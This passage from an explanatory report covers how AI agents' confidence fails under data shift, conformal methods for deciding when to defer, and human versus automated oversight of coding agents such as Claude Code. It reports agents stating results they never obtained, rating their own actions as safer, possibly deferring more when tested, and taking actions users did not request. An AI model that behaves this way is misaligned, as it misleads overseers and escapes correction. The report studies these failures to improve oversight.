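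Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as data move further from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with stronger distortion, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, left a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 across the distortions, but the error was 0.180 or more for the worst quarter of them. When they scrambled some of the inputs in advertising data, the median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it, so a correction fitted to the original data can make calibration worse when the data change.

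### Why requests for help may not rise with errors

An agent that escalates when its confidence is low depends on that confidence falling when it is likely to be wrong. If a change in the data lowers its accuracy but hardly changes its confidence, the agent will make more mistakes without asking for help much more often.

Suppose an agent acts alone when its confidence is at least 0.75. It handles 1,000 familiar cases, on which it is perfectly calibrated, and then 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

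| Confidence | Familiar cases | Right (%) | Unfamiliar cases | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 95 | 550 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 80 | 230 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 50 | 220 | 30 |

On the familiar cases, the agent makes 30 + 40 = 70 mistakes and escalates 200 times. On the unfamiliar ones, it makes 165 + 115 = 280 mistakes and escalates 220 times. Mistakes quadruple, but escalations rise by only a tenth, which a supervisor could easily attribute to chance. If an escalation counts as 1 and a mistake as 4, the total rises from 480 to 1,340, which is more than the 1,000 it would have been if the agent had escalated every case.

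Current language models can behave much like this. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, such as 77 categories for a bank customer's message. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 91.1% on familiar tasks to 55.4% on the bank messages, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.084 to 0.400. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 99.5% to 95.4%.

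A stricter threshold doesn't always help. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, even the most confident 5% of decisions on the bank messages and a set of financial news were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. Saeed and colleagues also removed the right option from some lists, leaving only wrong choices. Their full method, which combines several signs of uncertainty, still abstained on only about 40% of these cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that interpret satellite images. As the shift grew, setting aside the least confident 10% of cases stopped improving accuracy on the rest, and for the most overconfident models it lowered accuracy.

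A change in the data can also make a system defer too often. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied them to another test, ARC Challenge. With two of the models, the system then answered no questions.

### Changes of users, tools, settings and task length

A threshold that works on average can fail for a new group of users. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a simple classifier to sort news in 16 African languages, with one conformal threshold for all of them. The system deferred 9.5% of Somali articles, but needed to defer 42.9% to meet its 90% target in that language. A second task, judging the sentiment of tweets, included two languages absent from the training data. The system deferred most tweets in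 those languages, so its confidence responded to the change. But its labels for the tweets it didn't defer were only 34% correct in one language and 38% in the other, about the same as guessing among the three possible labels.

Tools can fail without giving the agent any reason for doubt. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be general suspicion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools, the agent confidently stated a final result it had never obtained. The figure reached 38% for faults that returned partial data. In the runs that ended this way, the agent accepted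 the bad data when it first saw them, so a rule to ask when in doubt would probably not have made it ask.

The developer's own changes can also make calibration less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated models under one group of settings, then ran them with different numerical precision and output randomness. On one dataset, the average chance that the conformal set contained the right answer fell from 90.2% to 63.9%. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on a third dataset, MobileActions, it hardly changed. Further training raises the same problem. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning changes how an agent acts and uses tools, and calls it an open question how well older confidence estimators carry over.

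Deferral itself also changes the data. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose ReDAct's uncertainty threshold from games that the small model played alone. Once the larger model takes some of the moves, the small model reaches different situations and its uncertainty scores change. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold during trial games in which the small model can hand moves to the larger one.

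A threshold chosen on short tasks is also likely to work poorly on longer ones. In the web research tasks described earlier, Li and colleagues found that average confidence was 77% halfway through a run, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, with an ECE of 0.34. These tasks are hard as well as long, so length alone may not explain the gap between confidence and success.

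Some of the calibration agents learn in training carries over to new conditions. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained agents to report calibrated confidence while using a simulated search tool, and these agents remained better calibrated than untrained ones when they switched to a noisy live search service. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on two sets of general questions, though gaps remained. A developer can expect such training to reduce miscalibration, but still has to measure what remains after each change.

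### Why conformal guarantees lapse

KnowNo's guarantee, 90% in the earlier example, depends on new cases being exchangeable with the old ones. Harder cases tend to have higher nonconformity scores. If 30% of the new scores are above the old cut-off, the robot keeps the right action only 70% of the time, and this drop can't be detected from the old cases.

Saeed and colleagues tested how often several methods failed to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given. They ran 27 tests on each of two models, covering nine kinds of shifted data. Conformal sets missed the target in 14 tests with one model and 9 with the other, although they are designed to limit the error rate across all cases, not just the answered ones. A threshold certified for the error rate among answered cases did better when it used a learned score that combined several measures of uncertainty, missing the target in 5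 and 3 tests. But like the conformal guarantee, its certificate covered only data similar to the calibration data. With a 5% target, thresholds certified only on familiar data usually made the system abstain on every shifted case.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair the guarantee by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input x is

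w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among old cases).

For a new input x, calibration case i then counts for a share

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The system adds up the calibration cases' shares, starting from the lowest score, and sets the new cut-off at the score where the total first reaches or exceeds 1 − ε. Here ε is the allowed error rate. If the total never reaches 1 − ε, the system keeps every option. When all the weights are equal, each of the n calibration cases has a share of 1/(n + 1), and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

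Suppose a robot has 100 calibration cases, 80 with clear instructions and 20 with vague ones. Its cut-off excludes the right action in 4 of the clear cases (5%) and 6 of the vague ones (30%), an overall error rate of 10%. In a new household, half the instructions are vague. If the robot's error rate for each kind stays the same, its overall error rate will be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

Each clear case now gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each vague one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The excluded cases have a combined weight of 4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 17.5 out of 100, so the developer can see the problem before anyone has labelled a case from the new household. The developer then loosens the cut-off until the excluded share, including the new case's share, is no more than 10%. With the looser cut-off, the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

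Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. A common estimate of its effective size is

(Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)²,

which is 64 in this example instead of 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without shift and 82.2% with it. Using the right weights raised the figure under shift to 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the right weights, but a developer can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and use its odds that an input is new, p/(1 − p), as the weight. With weights estimated this way, the intervals contained the true value 91.0% of the time.

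Those measurements had only five input variables, whereas an agent's input may be thousands of words, which makes the ratio much harder to estimate. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method requires the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well. Reweighting also fails if some new cases have no counterpart among the old ones, because there are no matching old cases to give more weight to.

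The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. If an update changes what a command does, the agent may receive the same instructions as before, but the right action is different. All the weights are then 1, so the cut-off doesn't move.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combined reweighting with drift monitoring in a simulated agent whose tools became less reliable. After the change, a method that scored only the final answer had an error risk of 0.104. Scoring the whole trajectory reduced this to 0.013, and adding reweighting and monitoring reduced it to 0.006. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring the earlier steps, where the tool errors occurred.

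### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method starts from the target error rate ε and adjusts the working level ε_t after every case:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if the set contained it, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower level produces larger sets, so an agent that misses too often starts to ask more often.

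They prove that over T cases the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(ε_1, 1 − ε_1) + γ) / (Tγ),

where ε_1 is the starting level. With the values above, this is 181/T. After 1,000 cases the guarantee is only that the error rate is no higher than about 28%, and after 10,000 no higher than about 12%. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up the response, but the sets then swing between too large and too small.

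The adaptive method did well at forecasting how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method's intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's stayed near the 90% target. Gibbs and Candès chose this and three other examples because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also worked on the other eight stocks they examined.

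An agent can meet an average error target over a long period and still do badly on a particular day. For example, it could meet a 10% target by asking about everything on nine days and getting everything wrong on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes this long-run guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one.

The method also requires feedback on whether each set contained the right answer. For share prices, this feedback arrives every day. An agent's supervisor gets it when the agent asks, but may never get it when the agent acts alone. If the developer counts every action without a complaint as a success, each hidden mistake raises the working level, so the agent asks less often when it should ask more.

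### Signals other than the agent's confidence

A *novelty detector* measures how far an input is from familiar ones. Used alone, it is a poor guide to when an agent should defer, because a model can answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Kamath and colleagues ranked questions by how likely they were to come from SQuAD, their system could answer only 37.9% of them while keeping 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when it ranked them by the model's own probability. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, distance from familiar inputs predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 0.50 is chance. Some questions that looked familiar still got confident wrong answers.

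A change in the data can be easier to detect across a stream of cases than in a single case. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in a model's last 50 decisions with its usual mix. This method caught 95% to 99% of shifts in how common each answer was. Detectors based on confidence or on the inputs missed these shifts. But the shifts had not lowered accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to check the agent's work but doesn't prove that it has got worse.

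Disagreement between models is more useful for single cases. In the photograph tests by Ovadia and colleagues, averaging ten separately trained networks gave a median ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.127 for one network, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The ten-network average still had an ECE of at least 0.110 on the worst quarter of distortions. For language models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that when the language of the questions changed, an agreement-based method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for an agent to ask, but agreement on unfamiliar cases is only weak support for acting alone, because models can share a mistake.

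A separate program that predicts an agent's success can be unreliable on a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested predictors on coding agents whose runs were not in the training data. Calibration errors usually differed little between agents. But when the predictor forecast success for GPT-5-mini, its confidence was persistently about 14 points too high. A developer who switches models would need to check the predictor again.

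Random audits avoid these problems because people choose the cases by chance and check the results themselves. In the example with 1,000 cases, checking 50 of the actions the agent took alone would turn up about 4 mistakes on familiar cases and 18 on unfamiliar ones. That difference is easy to notice, even though the number of escalations barely changed.

Audits also provide the labels for a new threshold. Vangala and Vangala found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough, provided they came from the cases the system would handle. When they calibrated on one published part of the tweet collection and tested on another, the prediction sets contained the right label for 80% of tweets in Moroccan Arabic, against a target of 90%.

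Rare mistakes are much harder to find this way. If one action in 1,000 is disastrous, an audit of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one. Feedback for the adaptive method also arrives slowly. If people check one case in 20 and the developer uses only those cases to update the error level, collecting 10,000 outcomes takes 200,000 cases. An audit also happens after the action, so it can improve the next threshold but can't restore a branch the agent has already deleted.

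## Stops chosen by Claude Code and limits set from outside

Besides audits, an agent needs limits that apply before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds. The Claude model that runs it can choose to stop and ask the user a question, and permission prompts or an automated check can hold back an action whether or not Claude has doubts about it. Anthropic has published figures on both, which are useful for deciding who should set an agent's limits.

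### When Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. The most common reasons for Claude's stops were:

| Reason | Share of stops (%) |
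|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35 |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
| Requesting missing passwords or access | 12 |
| Getting approval before an action | 11 |

Some of these stops are weak evidence of how the agent judges its own uncertainty. An agent without a password it needs can't continue, however confident it is. The 13% of stops made to clarify a request are the closest to the clarifying questions in earlier experiments.

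Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the figures may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work. Complex tasks also tend to take more steps, which gives Claude more occasions to ask. If a complex task took ten times as many steps as a simple one and led to twice as many questions, Claude would be asking only a fifth as often per step. The figures also don't show whether Claude asked on the tasks that would otherwise have failed, which researchers would need to know to measure discrimination.

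Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic, by contrast, had found more questions than interruptions. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. A question could have prevented some of these corrections, though not those caused by an ordinary bug or a change of mind. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so their sessions may not be typical either.

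### Approval prompts and dangerous commands

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because careful users would approve 99% of commands if they saw reason to refuse only one in a hundred. To test how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The company's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate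 stayed the same.

The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch a threat to their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

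Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Developers report paying limited attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners and found that 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code,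 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some approval prompts give the user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive user would have to open the script to make an informed decision.

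### A check that ignores the agent's confidence

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files run without this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A separate model examines most other actions before they run.

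That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action. The decision therefore depends on what the action would do and whether the user authorised it, not on how confident the agent is. In the case of the old branches, the user's vague request doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server, even if the agent is certain that the user wanted this.

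In a test on Anthropic's internal traffic, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. The check can therefore bring in the user when Claude's own confidence would not have led it to ask.

### Arguments for letting the agent decide when to ask

Anthropic argues that, as well as using permission systems, developers should train models to recognise their own uncertainty and alert people to problems.

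One argument for letting the agent choose when to stop is that people writing rules can list dangerous commands, but they can't foresee every difficulty, such as two jobs matching a request or a test failing in a confusing way. A list of forbidden commands also wouldn't prevent most misunderstandings, which are a common reason for stepping in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers said they most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

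But the agent has to notice the difficulty. It can easily notice a missing password, and it can often tell when a request matches two jobs. It is much worse at noticing that its finished work is wrong, as the overconfident forecasts of coding agents showed. The argument therefore applies well to gaps the agent can identify but poorly to mistakes it takes for success.

A second argument is that human attention is scarce. Chow's rule can show how much this matters. Let r be the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, c_w the cost of the harm and c_l the cost of asking. If the reviewer approves every harmless action, asking reduces the expected cost when

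r > c_l / (d × c_w).

Suppose a harmful action is 100 times as bad as the interruption of asking a question. If the reviewer catches every harmful action, the agent should ask when the risk of harm is above 1%. If the reviewer catches only 17% of harmful actions, that threshold rises to 5.9%, and if the reviewer catches 5%, it rises to 20%. Unnecessary prompts take time, and they can also make later prompts less useful if they make the reviewer less careful.

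In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. As Turan points out, the simulation assumes this fatigue, so it doesn't show how quickly real people tire. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session, which is below the simulated reviewer's minimum.

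People's limited attention is a reason to ask fewer questions, but an automated check also reduces the number of prompts. Limited attention therefore favours the agent's own stops only if they use that attention better. Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that some of these stops do. Reviewing a plan was 13 times as likely to change what happened next. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. But a plan also contains more to object to than a single command, so part of the difference may not come from better use of attention.

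People can also supervise without approving each step. Anthropic found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching the agent, and advises policymakers not to require approval of every action. Interrupting works well when the user can undo a mistake, but it is too late once the agent has done something irreversible. Of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

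### Arguments for limits that people impose

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It defines five levels by what the user does. The user operates the agent at the lowest level and, at the next three, collaborates with it, advises it or approves its important actions. At the highest level, the user only observes and can switch the agent off. A developer can make a very capable agent work at a low level by requiring it to consult the user before each action.

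*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, places Claude Code anywhere from the first level of autonomy to the fourth, depending on the mode the user selects. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly treats capability as one input in deciding how much autonomy to allow. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, take the stricter position that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

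The best reason for outside limits is that the fault behind an error can also hide it from the agent. An agent that has misread "old branches" as the shared ones has no doubt to report. In the off-switch game, too, a robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in ten language models, which tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own. In a test on code patches, the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.99 when a model judged its patch in a fresh conversation to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones.

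Merely telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. Kaddour and colleagues had coding models review patches in separate conversations, which may be why they found no sign that the models favoured their own work. A fresh conversation removes one source of error, but a reviewer can still lack the knowledge to find the fault.

This argument shows that an agent's own stops are not enough, but they can still be useful. An outside check may detect that a deletion is irreversible without identifying which branches the user meant, which the agent can find out by asking.

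Another argument is that the agent doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes. Baumann and colleagues describe users as supervising agents to make up for how rarely the agents ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, models that weren't told how much harm a mistake would do acted as if they were assuming very different amounts, and none of these amounts came from anyone who would have to repair the damage.

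Telling the agent how bad each outcome would be solves only part of this problem, because the models in that study still sometimes misapplied this information. People can instead set these values in a separate program, which can do the calculation more consistently than the agent. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. If an agent deletes shared branches, the user's colleagues lose their work, which is a reason for a team to set some limits that individual users can't change.

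Someone also has to be responsible for what an agent does. Feng and colleagues recommend the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work, partly because mistakes made without the user's involvement can raise questions of accountability and have legal consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have adopted a common approach in which the agent pauses before an important action and continues only after a person's explicit, recorded decision.

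A record shows who approved an action, but not whether they understood it. A developer who has clicked through 50 prompts may be formally responsible for a command they never read. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at the level where the user only approves. It would be fairer to assign some of the responsibility to whoever decided how many prompts the user would get and what information each would contain.

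Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make that decision explicit. An outside body, such as a government agency, would set the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To test an agent, evaluators would let it work alone, then add human help until it reached a chosen success rate. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, which fits the evidence that calibration can fail after such changes.

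The success rate in such a test is an average, so it can hide rare but severe mistakes. A model that suspects it is being tested may also defer more often than it does in ordinary use, and the certificate would then allow too much autonomy. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as including audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. Comparing how often an agent asks in tests and in ordinary use could reveal whether it defers more when tested, provided the tasks are similar.

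### Fixed limits with questions inside them

The two approaches can be combined if people set the costs and forbid some actions, and the agent decides when to ask about the rest. Developers seem to want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which a fixed rule can enforce. Another 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which depends on the agent noticing the ambiguity. (Respondents could choose both.)

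Suppose a company decides that wrongly deleting a shared branch is 100 times as bad as asking a question, and a local copy four times as bad. The agent may act alone above 99% confidence on shared branches and above 75% on local ones. If it is 90% sure which branches the user means, it deletes the local copies and asks about the shared branches. But if it misreads the request and is 99.5% sure of its reading, it passes both thresholds and deletes the wrong branches without asking. Only a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to name any shared branch before the agent deletes it, would prevent the mistake.

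Fixed rules are most useful where the required confidence is too high to verify from past cases, as 99% often is. Their drawback is that the agent sometimes asks when its own choice was right.

Claude Code already works partly this way. Anthropic supplies more than 20 rules for what the check should block, and companies can add actions that it must never allow, even if a user requests them. Claude can still ask questions about anything the rules permit. Despite the results of its test, Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

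Letting each user write the rules may not work as well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another decided only on those a model flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

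| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for unrequested actions approved (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 through.

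Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone accepted one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the approval rate was still 61% for people with their own rules and 32% for those asked to approve every action. Part of this gap arises because people who chose "never" for a kind of action received no prompts for it, so the prompts went to less cautious people. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. The actions had no real consequences. The "ask" rules depended on the kind of action, not on the assistant's uncertainty, so the study tests how people set limits but not how well an agent asks within them.

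The model in the second group picked out all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved 46% of them. In this study, finding the right actions to ask about was easier than getting people to refuse them. A company that wants to enforce a limit should therefore use a "never" rule, and keep "ask" for cases where the user could reasonably approve or refuse.

An agent could also use a user's answers to learn when to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that does this but keeps fixed stops for high-risk changes. In one test, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, so the agent checked in less often about low-risk plans, but it still had to stop for changes to security-sensitive files. The fixed stops matter because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. With an approval rate of 97%, such a system would classify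 Claude Code's users as wanting fewer questions, even those who had stopped reading them.
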